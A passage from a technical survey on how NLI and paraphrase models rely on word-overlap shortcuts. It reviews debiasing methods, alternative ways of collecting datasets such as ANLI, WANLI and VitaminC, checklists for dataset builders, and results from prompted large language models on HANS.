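What the main model learns from a pair depends on the gradient, which in ordinary training is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. For this pair, the gradient is 0.40 if the label is entailment and 0.60 if it is not, a ratio of 1 to 1.5. It is 0.07 and 0.93 under product of experts, and 0.04 and 0.54 under reweighting, a ratio of 1 to 13.5 in both cases. With two labels, the two methods therefore give counterexamples the same relative weight, though product of experts produces larger gradients.

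About 89 percent of MNLI's full-overlap training pairs are entailments. If the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.89 for all of them, the product already matches that rate when the main model gives each label 0.5. The main model therefore gains nothing by learning that full overlap suggests entailment, and can reduce its loss on these pairs only by learning to identify the exceptions.

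### Keeping the easy pairs

The discounted pairs also contain useful information. When He and colleagues deleted every MNLI pair that their overlap classifier got right, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5 to 51.7 percent. With product of experts it fell only to 81.7 percent. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed a narrower set, the high-overlap entailments and the contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. Ordinary training on the rest gave 58.9 percent on MNLI and 54.3 percent on HANS, so deletion did not solve the problem either.

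Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularization, which keeps every pair but teaches the model to be less sure of the easy ones. They first train an ordinary BERT as a teacher. A second BERT then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities t(y) after this adjustment:

target(y) = t(y)^(1−β) / Σ t(k)^(1−β)

Here β is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. If the teacher gives entailment 0.9 and β is also 0.9, the target for entailment is 0.55. If β is 0.1, the target is 0.88. In both cases, the second BERT still learns that entailment is the more likely answer. On MNLI, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 5.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the ordinary model.

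### Training again on forgettable pairs

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* adds a second round of fine-tuning without changing the loss. A pair is forgettable if a model labels it correctly at some point in training and wrongly later, or never labels it correctly. A bag-of-words model trained for five passes over MNLI had 63,390 forgettable pairs, about a sixth of the dataset. The paper fine-tunes BERT on all of MNLI for three passes, then on only the forgettable pairs for three more at a lower learning rate.

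In MNLI as a whole, the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, it is 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for the others. The second round therefore counteracts the overlap cue, even though the bag-of-words model was not designed specifically to detect overlap.

Two control experiments support the method. A second round of training on 63,390 random pairs raised accuracy on HANS by less than a point. Training on the forgettable pairs alone, without the first round, gave an accuracy of only 68.2 percent on MNLI and 55.4 percent on HANS. The forgettable pairs seem to help a model that has already learned the task, but they work poorly as the only training data.

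### Adding a few hundred transformed sentences

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* examines whether BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, or has that knowledge but was not trained on examples showing that it matters for NLI. If BERT has the knowledge, training it on a few examples of one construction should also improve its accuracy on others.

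A program swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI and labeled each original and its swapped version as a non-entailed pair. For example, it paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some of the new sentences are odd, and some labels are doubtful, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer. Adding 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the training data left accuracy on MNLI at 84 percent.

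| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed, subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-entailed, relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Non-entailed, passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Entailed, passive | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| All non-entailed overlap pairs | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| All entailed overlap pairs | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

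The relative clauses are good evidence for the second explanation, because the added pairs were not designed to teach them. The passives support the first explanation. With 1,215 added pairs, BERT got 67 percent of the entailed passives and 13 percent of the non-entailed ones right, an average of 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. Adding passive sentences did not help either. Accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs rose only from 5 to 23 percent, and on the constituent pairs from 13 to 18 percent.

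Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement, so simply showing BERT that scrambled sentences support no conclusion was not enough.

### Gains on HANS

The next table gives BERT's overall accuracy. The first two rows come from Clark and colleagues, and the others from the studies that proposed each method.

| Method | MNLI before | MNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
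|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 84.2% | 83.5% | 62.4% | 69.2% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 83.0% | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3% | 84.3% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Forgettable pairs | 84.4% | 83.1% | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| 405 subject-object swaps | 84% | 84% | 57% | 63% |

Each method gains between 5 and 8 points on HANS and loses at most 1.3 on MNLI. But the baseline varies between studies. BERT with ordinary training scored 62.9 percent on HANS in one of these studies, 57 percent in another, and 52.4 percent in *UNMASK* in 2026. A method's score therefore means little without a baseline from the same study.

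The methods can also make results less stable. Utama and colleagues found that the standard deviation of HANS scores over five runs was 1.1 points for ordinary BERT and 2.6 for product of experts. In *UNMASK*, product of experts raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS to 63.8 percent. Its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs averaged 54.3 percent with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so the method could appear to solve the problem in one run and help only modestly in the next.

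Some of the gain has little to do with overlap. Utama and colleagues also trained a second BERT on the teacher's unadjusted probabilities, without using the weak model. It scored 64.4 percent on HANS, which accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points that confidence regularization gained. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training BERT with a weak model that was given only the hypothesis, and so could not detect overlap, raised the F1 score on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 7.8 with ordinary training to 79.8. Using the overlap classifier instead raised it to 70.9. The overlap classifier was better on the other two heuristics.

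Longer training may explain part of this. He et al. trained BERT for four passes over the data in the ordinary way and eight with product of experts. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improves its HANS scores in every setting tested, although Rajaee et al. saw little benefit from twenty. A fair test of any of these methods needs a baseline trained for the same number of passes.

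The forgettable-pairs study found another partial explanation for the improvement. Ordinary BERT could already separate many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones, but only with a very high probability cutoff for answering "entailment". After the second round of training, the usual cutoff of 0.5 worked best. Some of the improvement therefore comes from correcting BERT's overconfidence in entailment, and raising the cutoff might have achieved much the same without retraining.

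### Gains on PAWS

The drawbacks are greater for paraphrase identification. *DBR* (2025) proposes a penalty for models whose answers depend on tokens that look like shortcuts, and compares it with earlier methods on QQP and PAWS. The table also includes the result for forgettable pairs, which comes from a separate study.

| Method | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 91.0% | 33.5% |
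| DBR | 90.7% | 41.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 89.0% | 43.0% |
| Forgettable pairs | 89.0% | 48.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 86.6% | 56.8% |
| Reweighting | 85.2% | 57.4% |

Learned-mixin is Clark and colleagues' version of product of experts. Methods that gain more on PAWS tend to lose more on QQP. Even the best PAWS score is below the 72 percent a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". The result for forgettable pairs has a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

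Utama and colleagues reported that ordinary BERT got 96.9 percent of the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP right and 9.8 percent of the non-paraphrases. BERT trained with product of experts got 71.0 and 49.9 percent. Overall accuracy rose by more than 20 points, mostly because the model answered "paraphrase" less often and most of the pairs are non-paraphrases. The average accuracy over the two labels rose only from 53 to 60 percent.

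QQP is a hard case for these methods because a model can solve most of it from overlap alone. Utama and colleagues found that a model with only overlap features solved almost 80 percent of QQP's training pairs and was more than 80 percent confident in the right answer on 53 percent of them, compared with 12 percent on MNLI. Discounting more than half the dataset leaves the main model much less to learn from. He and colleagues point out that if the weak model solved every pair, the main model would receive no training signal, and they conclude that such a dataset needs new data.

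The methods can increase the benefit of adding new data. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP, ordinary BERT reached 71.6 percent on a separate set of about 10,000 PAWS pairs, and BERT trained with confidence regularization reached 77.1 percent.

### Knowing the shortcut in advance

Two of the five features in Clark and colleagues' weak model are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words occur in the premise. These are close to the definitions of HANS's categories, so the designers in effect built knowledge of the test into the method. They also chose one setting, in a variant of learned-mixin, by its score on the test set, a caveat they acknowledge. Neither would be possible on a new dataset with an unknown shortcut.

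Using forgettable pairs only partly avoids this requirement. The second round of training on them did not improve results on the tests by Naik and colleagues, on a set of adversarially collected NLI pairs, or on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. When the researchers found the forgettable pairs with a model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on this last set rose from 76.5 to 78.0 percent. The choice of weak model still determines which shortcut the method removes. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) deliberately uses a hypothesis-only weak model on all of SNLI.

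Rajaee and colleagues used TinyBERT, a small general-purpose language model, as the weak model in product of experts. This lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI but raised it from 56.9 to 71.6 percent on WANLI, a set of pairs that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers filtered. RoBERTa's accuracy on WANLI rose almost as much. WANLI does not consist of pairs designed to mislead models that rely on overlap, so the gains are some evidence that the method helps beyond HANS, though they may come partly from the models answering "entailment" less often.

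Training based on knowledge of one shortcut can hurt a model on another task. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) compared two methods for fine-tuning large language models. Razor, which starts from prior knowledge of the bias, did worse on PAWS than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which looks for biases automatically, improved results on both HANS and PAWS.

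*UNMASK* also automates the search for shortcuts. A language model reads training pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label and that the trained classifier demonstrably uses. It then builds a training set in which each pattern occurs equally often with every label, and retrains the classifier's last layer on it. This raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. On sentiment classification, the search found patterns in the data that the model did not use, and correcting for them did not help.

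### Overcorrection

Clark and colleagues derive the product-of-experts formula by assuming that, once the label is known, the overlap features carry no information about the rest of the pair. This assumption often fails. Suppose the main model can recognize a group of pairs, such as long questions, for which the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 although only half of them are entailments. For the product to come out at 0.5, the main model has to give entailment 0.1. At test time the weak model is removed, so the main model will lean strongly towards non-entailment on such pairs.

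Clark and colleagues deliberately produced this effect. They added a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually revealed the label, and a second token that showed when the first was unreliable. When the first token was random, an unbiased model would have given the label it indicated an average probability of 33 percent. The model trained with product of experts gave it 22.5 percent, so it had learned to treat the token as evidence against that label.

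Learned-mixin addresses this by letting the main model decide how far to trust the weak one on each pair x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x)·log b)

The model learns the factor g(x), which is never negative, during training. In the same experiment, g dropped to zero when the first token was random, and the indicated label got 34.5 percent. But the model can also set g near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which may be why learned-mixin gained only 1.6 points on HANS. A penalty that discourages this raised the gain to 3.8 points.

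These methods also do little for low-overlap entailments, which models already reject too often.

### Several shortcuts at once

Training a model not to use one shortcut can make it more vulnerable to another. In *SMoA*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) further trained an MNLI-trained RoBERTa model on HANS pairs. Its accuracy on a test of the overlap heuristics rose from 71.5 to 87.3 percent, but its accuracy on one test of hypothesis-only cues fell from 75.9 to 72.7 percent. When they trained against hypothesis-only cues instead, accuracy on another test of those cues rose by more than 6 points, but accuracy on a set of mixed stress tests fell by 5 points.

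Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simplified linear classifier. Each cue has a strength, and the classifier gets an example right if

strength of real evidence + shortcuts that point the right way − shortcuts that mislead > 0

Suppose the real evidence has strength 2, overlap 3 and a negation cue 1.5. On a pair where overlap favors the wrong label and the negation cue happens to favor the right one, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. If training removes only the negation cue, the total becomes −1 and the classifier is wrong, because the cue no longer offsets the overlap.

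Alavi proves that the worst case never gets worse in this model. The total for a pair on which both cues mislead rises from −2.5 to −1. The classifier is right on all such pairs once the real evidence outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so training need not remove every shortcut. Here, removing overlap alone would be enough, because the real evidence has a weight of 2 and the remaining shortcut has a weight of 1.5. Deep networks trained on images changed in the predicted directions, but the proof covers only linear classifiers with independent shortcuts, and overlap and hypothesis-only cues may well be dependent.

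SMoA (Sparse Mixture-of-Adapters) addresses several shortcuts together. It freezes the trained RoBERTa and inserts five small trainable modules, called adapters, at each of many points in the network. For each input, a gate selects two of the five. The adapters train on a mixture of three datasets, aimed at overlap, hypothesis-only cues and misleading single words. Average accuracy on seven NLI challenge tests rose from 77.9 to 81.4 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.2 percent.

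Most of that improvement seems to come from the mixture of data, since ordinary further training of the whole network on the same mixture reached an average of 80.2 percent. For paraphrase, SMoA raised accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 39.1 to 92.2 percent, but ordinary further training reached 89.7 percent, and both used a mixture that included PAWS pairs. Both methods lowered accuracy on QQP by more than 3 points. SMoA also needs a separate training set for each shortcut, must be trained again whenever someone finds a new one, and takes about 2.7 times as long as the original model to process an input.

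## Collecting pairs that do not reward overlap

When overlap alone solves most of a dataset, as it does with QQP, a model has little else to learn from, whatever the training method. Dataset builders have therefore tried collecting different pairs, for example by dropping the rule that candidates must share words or by paying people to write pairs that a strong model gets wrong. Most of these methods cost more than harvesting pairs with a filter, and they tend to introduce their own biases.

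### Candidates that need not share words

An early case comes from answer sentence selection, in which a system ranks sentences so that those answering a given question come first. For years the usual benchmark was QASent, which Wang and colleagues built in 2007 from the question-answering tracks of TREC, a series of public evaluations. They kept a candidate sentence only if it shared at least one content word with the question. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) object in *WIKIQA* that this excludes good answers, such as "Ultimately, the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule" for the question "How did Seminole war end?"

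WikiQA does not require a candidate sentence to share a content word with its question. Its 3,047 questions come from Bing search logs. Each is matched to a Wikipedia page that users had clicked on, and every sentence in the page's opening summary is a candidate. Crowd workers marked 1,473 of the 29,258 sentences as answers, and 20.3 percent of those answers share no content word with their question.

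The table compares three methods on both datasets by mean average precision, which is 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The network is a small convolutional network that processes neighboring words together.

| Method | QASent | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared words | 0.592 | 0.489 |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.619 |
| Neural network plus word counts | 0.695 | 0.652 |

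Counting words beat the network on QASent but clearly lost to it on WikiQA. QASent's filter probably explains part of this reversal, but the network also had more training questions on WikiQA (2,118, compared with 94 on QASent), which would favor it there. Adding word counts improved the network by 14 points on QASent and by 3 on WikiQA, so overlap was still useful evidence on WikiQA.

Without the filter, only 5 percent of WikiQA's candidate sentences are answers, and 1,805 of its questions have no answer among them. The choice of page may still favor shared words, since search engines rank pages partly by matching words.

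*PARADE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to paraphrases, using flashcards from the study website Quizlet. A flashcard has a term on the front and a definition on the back, so two users' definitions of the same term are a candidate pair whatever words they use. For "machine code", one user wrote "the lowest level of code made up of 0s and 1s" and another "binary instructions used by the cpu".

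Two definitions of one term often describe different aspects of it, though, so most random pairs would not be paraphrases. He et al. therefore grouped the definitions of each term by their averaged word vectors and paired only definitions within a group. They reasoned that definitions of the same aspect often share terms, so this step probably brought back some of the overlap that matching by topic had avoided.

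The finished PARADE dataset has 10,182 pairs, 47 percent of which are paraphrases. Many of the paraphrases have very little overlap, but only a few of the non-paraphrases have clear overlap. PARADE is therefore good for testing whether a model misses paraphrases in different words, but it is a weak test of whether the model accepts non-paraphrases in similar words.

Word matching seems to help little on PARADE. DecAtt, which ignores word order, had an accuracy of 54.0 percent, about the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". It did far better on QQP, though with far more training data than PARADE's 7,550 pairs.

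BERT-large reached 73.6 percent on PARADE, but its errors are hard to interpret because the pairs also require knowledge of computing. Three students from other fields had an accuracy of 62 percent on a sample of 100 pairs, compared with 90 percent on a sample from PAWS. A model can therefore fail on PARADE because it lacks information about what a CPU executes, even when overlap is not involved. The labels are also expensive because ordinary crowd workers could not supply them, so He and colleagues recruited 40 computer science students.

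### Pairs that people find by reading

For their Finnish corpus, Kanerva and colleagues had people choose the pairs. An annotator reads two independently written sets of subtitles for the same film or television episode side by side, in 15-minute stretches, and picks out passages with the same meaning. Software still selects which subtitles to compare, discarding versions that are almost identical or hardly alike. Where there are more than two versions, it takes the two that differ most in wording.

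The first release, in 2021, had 53,572 pairs and took 14 person-months. By 2023 the corpus had 104,645 pairs and had taken 30 person-months in total, a rate of about 3,500 pairs per person-month. About one pair in eight is a rewrite, which an annotator made by editing an imperfect paraphrase until the two passages were interchangeable.

This pace depends on texts full of paraphrases. A stretch of subtitles that contained any paraphrases yielded 17.6 candidates on average, while a pair of discussion forum messages yielded 1.7. The annotators worked about half as fast on news articles and forum messages as on subtitles, partly because the matching passages came in a different order. Film and television subtitles supplied 82 percent of the final pairs. Students' translations of the same text were even more productive, but Kanerva and colleagues could use few of them because each student had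 to give written consent.

The corpus has fewer trivial paraphrases than the harvested Finnish datasets, partly because the annotators skipped them. Less than 1 percent of its pairs differ only in word order, and less than 1 percent differ only in word endings, so few of its paraphrases have very high overlap.

It also has almost no non-paraphrases, because the people collecting pairs were told to look for paraphrases. Annotators judged 98 percent of the pairs to have the same meaning, at least in context, so the corpus cannot show on its own whether a model wrongly accepts pairs with high overlap. Kanerva and colleagues deliberately chose not to collect non-paraphrases, arguing that "find paraphrases" is a clearer instruction than "find related passages that are not paraphrases".

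A classifier trained only on the hand-picked pairs had an F1 of 37.5 percent on non-paraphrases in a separate test set, where they make up about two thirds of the pairs. Adding 84,000 automatically collected non-paraphrases to the training data raised that F1 to 83.8 percent. However, the added pairs were chosen partly for their low lexical similarity, so overlap again helps to predict the label.

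### Paying people to write difficult pairs

Instead of searching for unusual pairs, a builder can pay people to write them. In the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, Nighojkar and Licato gave crowd workers a sentence to restate and paid them according to a formula:

reward = mi / (1 + e^(5·b))²

Here mi is 1 if each sentence entails the other and 0 if not, and b is the pair's score on BLEURT, a trained measure of how similar two sentences are. BLEURT scores usually lie between −2.2 and 1.1. A pair that passes the entailment test earns less than one cent at a BLEURT score of 0.5, 25 cents at 0, 85 cents at −0.5 and 99 cents at −1. Workers could check the payment and revise before submitting. They made 5,007 attempts on 1,631 sentences, and 53 percent passed both tests.

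BLEURT does not measure lexical overlap directly, so a near-copy can get a low score. One worker restated "Treatment successful." as "The treatment was succesful", with a spelling mistake. This restatement scored −0.871, which the formula converts to 97 cents.

The labels are a bigger problem because a RoBERTa model trained on NLI data assigned them by deciding whether the sentences entailed each other. It accepted "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, and it rejected a pair in which one sentence placed Fort Lauderdale in Florida and the other left out the state. If the model shared the tendency of MNLI-trained models to miss entailments with very low overlap, it mislabeled many real paraphrases with few shared words, which restored the link between overlap and label. In the finished data, pairs with higher BLEURT scores are more likely to be labeled paraphrases, although accurate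 labels might show some of the same trend.

Adding 3,746 of the workers' pairs to the Twitter URL corpus raised a paraphrase model's Matthews correlation coefficient on held-out pairs from 0.22 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same RoBERTa model labeled the training and test pairs, so part of this gain may come from the paraphrase model learning to imitate RoBERTa's labels.

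For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed each writer a short passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that a strong model would get wrong. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model got a hypothesis wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and collected more hypotheses against it.

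| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT-large | RoBERTa models | RoBERTa models, further trained |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per verified example | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The full ANLI dataset has about 163,000 training pairs and 3,200 each for development and testing. The test pairs are all verified model errors, so Bowman's objection to test sets made from a model's mistakes applies to them. The training set also includes hypotheses that failed to fool the model, and nobody checked those.

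Writers who try to fool a model should expose any reliance on overlap, but they are free to exploit other weaknesses instead. In a sample of development pairs from ANLI's first round, 38 percent involved numbers or quantities and 53 percent needed outside facts or further reasoning. Nie and colleagues evaluated a RoBERTa model, trained with and without ANLI, on the tests by Naik and colleagues. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, but accuracy on the "and true is true" test of overlap went from 67.9 to 67.4 percent. The paper lists this test among those where ANLI seems particularly useful, but RoBERTa, the only model tested both ways, did not improve on it.

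ANLI does not eliminate hypothesis-only cues either. On the third round's test set, RoBERTa scored 44.4 percent with the full input and 42.8 percent when trained and tested on hypotheses alone. Guessing would score 33 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the pairs. That is plausible, but the hypotheses must still contain some cues, since the model scored about ten points above chance without the premise.

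### Letting a model write and people label

Crowd workers who write thousands of hypotheses fall back on a few habits, which probably explains MNLI's skew. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the pairs and people label them. They started from MNLI pairs on which a RoBERTa model's confidence in the right label had changed a lot during training, because these often include rare counterexamples. For each pair, they found four similar pairs with the same label, showed all five to GPT-3, and had it write new ones in the same pattern. They kept the half of the output on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most, and two crowd workers labeled each remaining pair.

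In one of the resulting pairs, the premise gives directions south from a park's southern entrance, and the hypothesis gives the same directions north from the northern entrance. Ten of the hypothesis's twelve distinct words occur in the premise, but the label is contradiction.

The workers could also revise the text, but only 3.54 percent of the 107,885 final pairs were revised. Liu and colleagues kept revisions small because more freedom might have brought back the workers' writing habits. RoBERTa did 11 percent better on HANS when trained on WANLI than when trained on MNLI, which is four times as large. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs would show how much of this gain comes from answering "entailment" less often.

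The labels also have weaknesses. When two workers disagreed about an unrevised pair, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. The classes are uneven, with 48 percent of the training pairs labeled neutral and only 15 percent labeled contradictions, so a model could gain accuracy by preferring "neutral".

### Small edits that reverse the label

PAWS gets its high-overlap counterexamples by swapping words within a sentence, while VitaminC gets them from Wikipedia edits, which often change one fact and leave the rest of the sentence alone. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC for fact verification, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The task is close to NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis.

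Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 35 percent involved a change of fact. For each of these, where possible, writers produced one claim supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new. In one revision, Prius sales rose from 4.7 to 5.264 million units, and the car's share of Toyota's sales fell from 66.8 to 65.4 percent. The claim for the old sentence was that the Prius sold less than 5 million units and had over 65.5 percent of sales, and the claim for the new sentence was that it sold more than 5 million and had less than 65.5 percent.

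Pairing each of two claims with each of two sentences gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted. Every claim and every sentence occurs once with each label, so neither a claim nor a sentence predicts the label on its own. The figures that changed do not occur in the claims, so each claim shares exactly the same words with both versions of the sentence, and overlap does not predict the label either. The writers had instructions to avoid copying phrases and values because copying would have given the supported pairs more overlap.

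A model trained on FEVER, an older fact verification dataset, changed its verdict only 56 percent of the time when the evidence changed in this way. With VitaminC in the training data, it changed its verdict 86 percent of the time, and its accuracy on FEVER fell by less than a percentage point.

Real edits tend to change certain kinds of fact, especially figures that go out of date. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), about 47 percent of the real revisions in VitaminC change a number. Schuster and colleagues had expected this skew and added 163,180 pairs based on invented changes to Wikipedia sentences, a third of the dataset's 488,904 pairs. The added pairs cover a wider range of facts but require paying people to write evidence as well as claims.

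VitaminC also gives some evidence that one kind of counterexample may not substitute for another. Schuster and colleagues trained a model on PAWS, where it reached an F1 of 93.4 percent, and then used it to decide whether a Wikipedia edit had changed a fact. It scored 60.5 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for a simple threshold on edit distance and 83.2 percent for the same kind of model trained on VitaminC. Learning to detect swapped words evidently did not prepare the model for ordinary edits, which usually replace words instead of moving them.

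### Filling every level of overlap

A more direct approach is to sort pairs by overlap and include both labels at each level. Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) did this in *MahaParaphrase* for Marathi, an Indian language with few such resources. The dataset has 4,000 paraphrases and 4,000 non-paraphrases, each group divided into five bands by Jaccard similarity, from 0–20 to 80–100 percent.

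Some of the pairs come from a large collection of Marathi text. The researchers compared its sentences with a sentence-embedding model and provisionally labeled a pair a paraphrase if its cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.99, and a non-paraphrase if it was below 0.8. They made other paraphrases by translating sentences into English and back. Four native speakers then checked and corrected every pair.

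All five bands contain both labels, but not in equal numbers, so overlap can still predict the label. A builder can measure how well with a rule that gives every pair the more common label in its band:

accuracy of the band rule = Σ max(Pₖ, Nₖ) / total number of pairs

where Pₖ and Nₖ are the numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases in band k. If both labels were equally common in every band, the rule would score 50 percent. Suppose instead that a dataset of this size had 400, 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 paraphrases from the lowest band to the highest, and the same numbers of non-paraphrases in reverse order. The rule would then score 5,200 / 8,000, or 65 percent, even though the labels balance overall and no band is empty.

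The collection method left other differences between the labels. Sentences in paraphrase pairs differ in length by 1.45 words on average, compared with 3.36 words in non-paraphrase pairs, so a model could use length difference as a shortcut. Back-translation supplied only paraphrases, so traces of machine translation may also be correlated with that label.

High-overlap non-paraphrases are the hardest pairs to collect, and the published examples raise doubts about their labels. In the highest-overlap band, the example is a sentence meaning "Didn't I make the correct prediction?" paired with itself, so the "non-paraphrase" label must be wrong. In the next band down, both sentences list the same schools as having a 100 percent pass rate, and the pair is again labeled "non-paraphrase". Jadhav and colleagues report an F1 of 88.7 percent for their best model, but give no score for a word-matching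 baseline.

### What to publish with a new dataset

Benchmark builders could find most of these skews before release with a few counts and simple baselines. They should run these checks on the final labels, after any human corrections, because each collection step can change the balance. Each band also needs enough pairs to estimate a model's accuracy precisely. With 100 pairs in a band, the standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points.

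| Figure to report | How to get it | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap by label | Count the pairs of each label in bands of overlap, with a separate band for pairs that use exactly the same words | The band rule scores well above the share of the most common label | QQP: 80% of same-word pairs are paraphrases, compared with 37% of all pairs |
| Length by label | Plot sentence length and the difference in length within pairs | The distributions differ between labels | MahaParaphrase: average difference of 1.45 words for paraphrases, 3.36 for non-paraphrases |
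| Word-matching baseline | Train a simple classifier on overlap and length features, and compare it with always giving the most common label | It scores close to a strong model | QASent: counting shared words beat a neural network |
| High-overlap pairs with the negative label | Count them, check a sample by hand and report accuracy on them separately | Too few to affect the overall score, or doubtful labels | PARADE: only a few; Finnish corpus: almost no non-paraphrases at all |
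| Low-overlap pairs with the positive label | Count them and report accuracy on them separately | A filter or an automatic judge removes them | QASent: no answers without a shared content word; WikiQA: 20.3% of answers |
| Single-sentence baseline | Train a model on one sentence of each pair | It scores above chance | ANLI, round 3: 42.8% from the hypothesis alone, where chance is 33% |

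## Models that were not trained on the benchmark

Most of the failures on HANS and PAWS come from models fine-tuned on MNLI or QQP, so the skew in those datasets could explain them. A prompted large language model, which only receives the question in words, has had no such fine-tuning. It may still have learned from ordinary text that sentences with the same words usually mean the same thing. Its pre-training text may also contain the benchmarks, which have been public for years. A good score from a prompted model can therefore come from surface cues, memorized items or working out how the two sentences relate.

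### Prompted scores on HANS and PAWS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues prompted eight models with 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic and a balanced sample of 3,000 MNLI pairs. They ran each test with instructions alone and again with three labeled examples drawn at random from MNLI. The HANS figures below are averages over the three heuristics.

| Model | Examples in prompt | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
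|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 85.6% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| | Three | 83.9% | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | None | 76.2% | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| | Three | 77.9% | 95.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 56.7% | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| | Three | 61.7% | 93.8% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 57.7% | 68.8% | 43.1% |
| | Three | 57.8% | 99.8% | 2.8% |

GPT-4 mostly avoided the error. Without examples, it got every non-entailed overlap pair right but only 73.5 percent of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Llama 2 70B with three examples called almost every HANS pair an entailment, much as fine-tuned BERT does. It was not giving the same answer to every pair it saw, because it scored higher on the MNLI sample than the 33 percent or so that doing so would have earned. Three examples are too few to teach a link between overlap and entailment, so the model had probably learned the link in pre-training, and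 the examples made it rely on it more.

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering did not always help. Gemini-Pro received the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them. In its written reasoning, it described the two statements as "syntactically identical" and concluded that one entailed the other. Yuan and colleagues find that step-by-step prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts, but some of that reduction comes from models answering "not entailed" more often, whether or not that is correct. With such a prompt, Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 16 to 58 percent on non-entailed pairs but fell from 98 to 55 percent on entailed pairs, so its overall accuracy stayed at about 57 percent.

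The newest HANS score for a strong prompted model seems to be from June 2025, when *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reported that GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS and 91 percent on MNLI without examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned BERT scored 52 percent on HANS in the same study. GPT-4o's HANS score is lower than GPT-4's average of about 90 percent in the 2024 tests, but the prompts and samples differed. Scores for the same model can differ widely between studies. GPT-3.5 averaged about 63 percent in the 2024 tests, while *When Does Meaning Backfire?* cites a score of 75 percent for it from Xuanli He and colleagues (2024).

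The 2025 study also shows that a HANS score can improve for the wrong reason. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82 to 87 percent on HANS but lowered it from 91 to 75 percent on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often, which helps on HANS.

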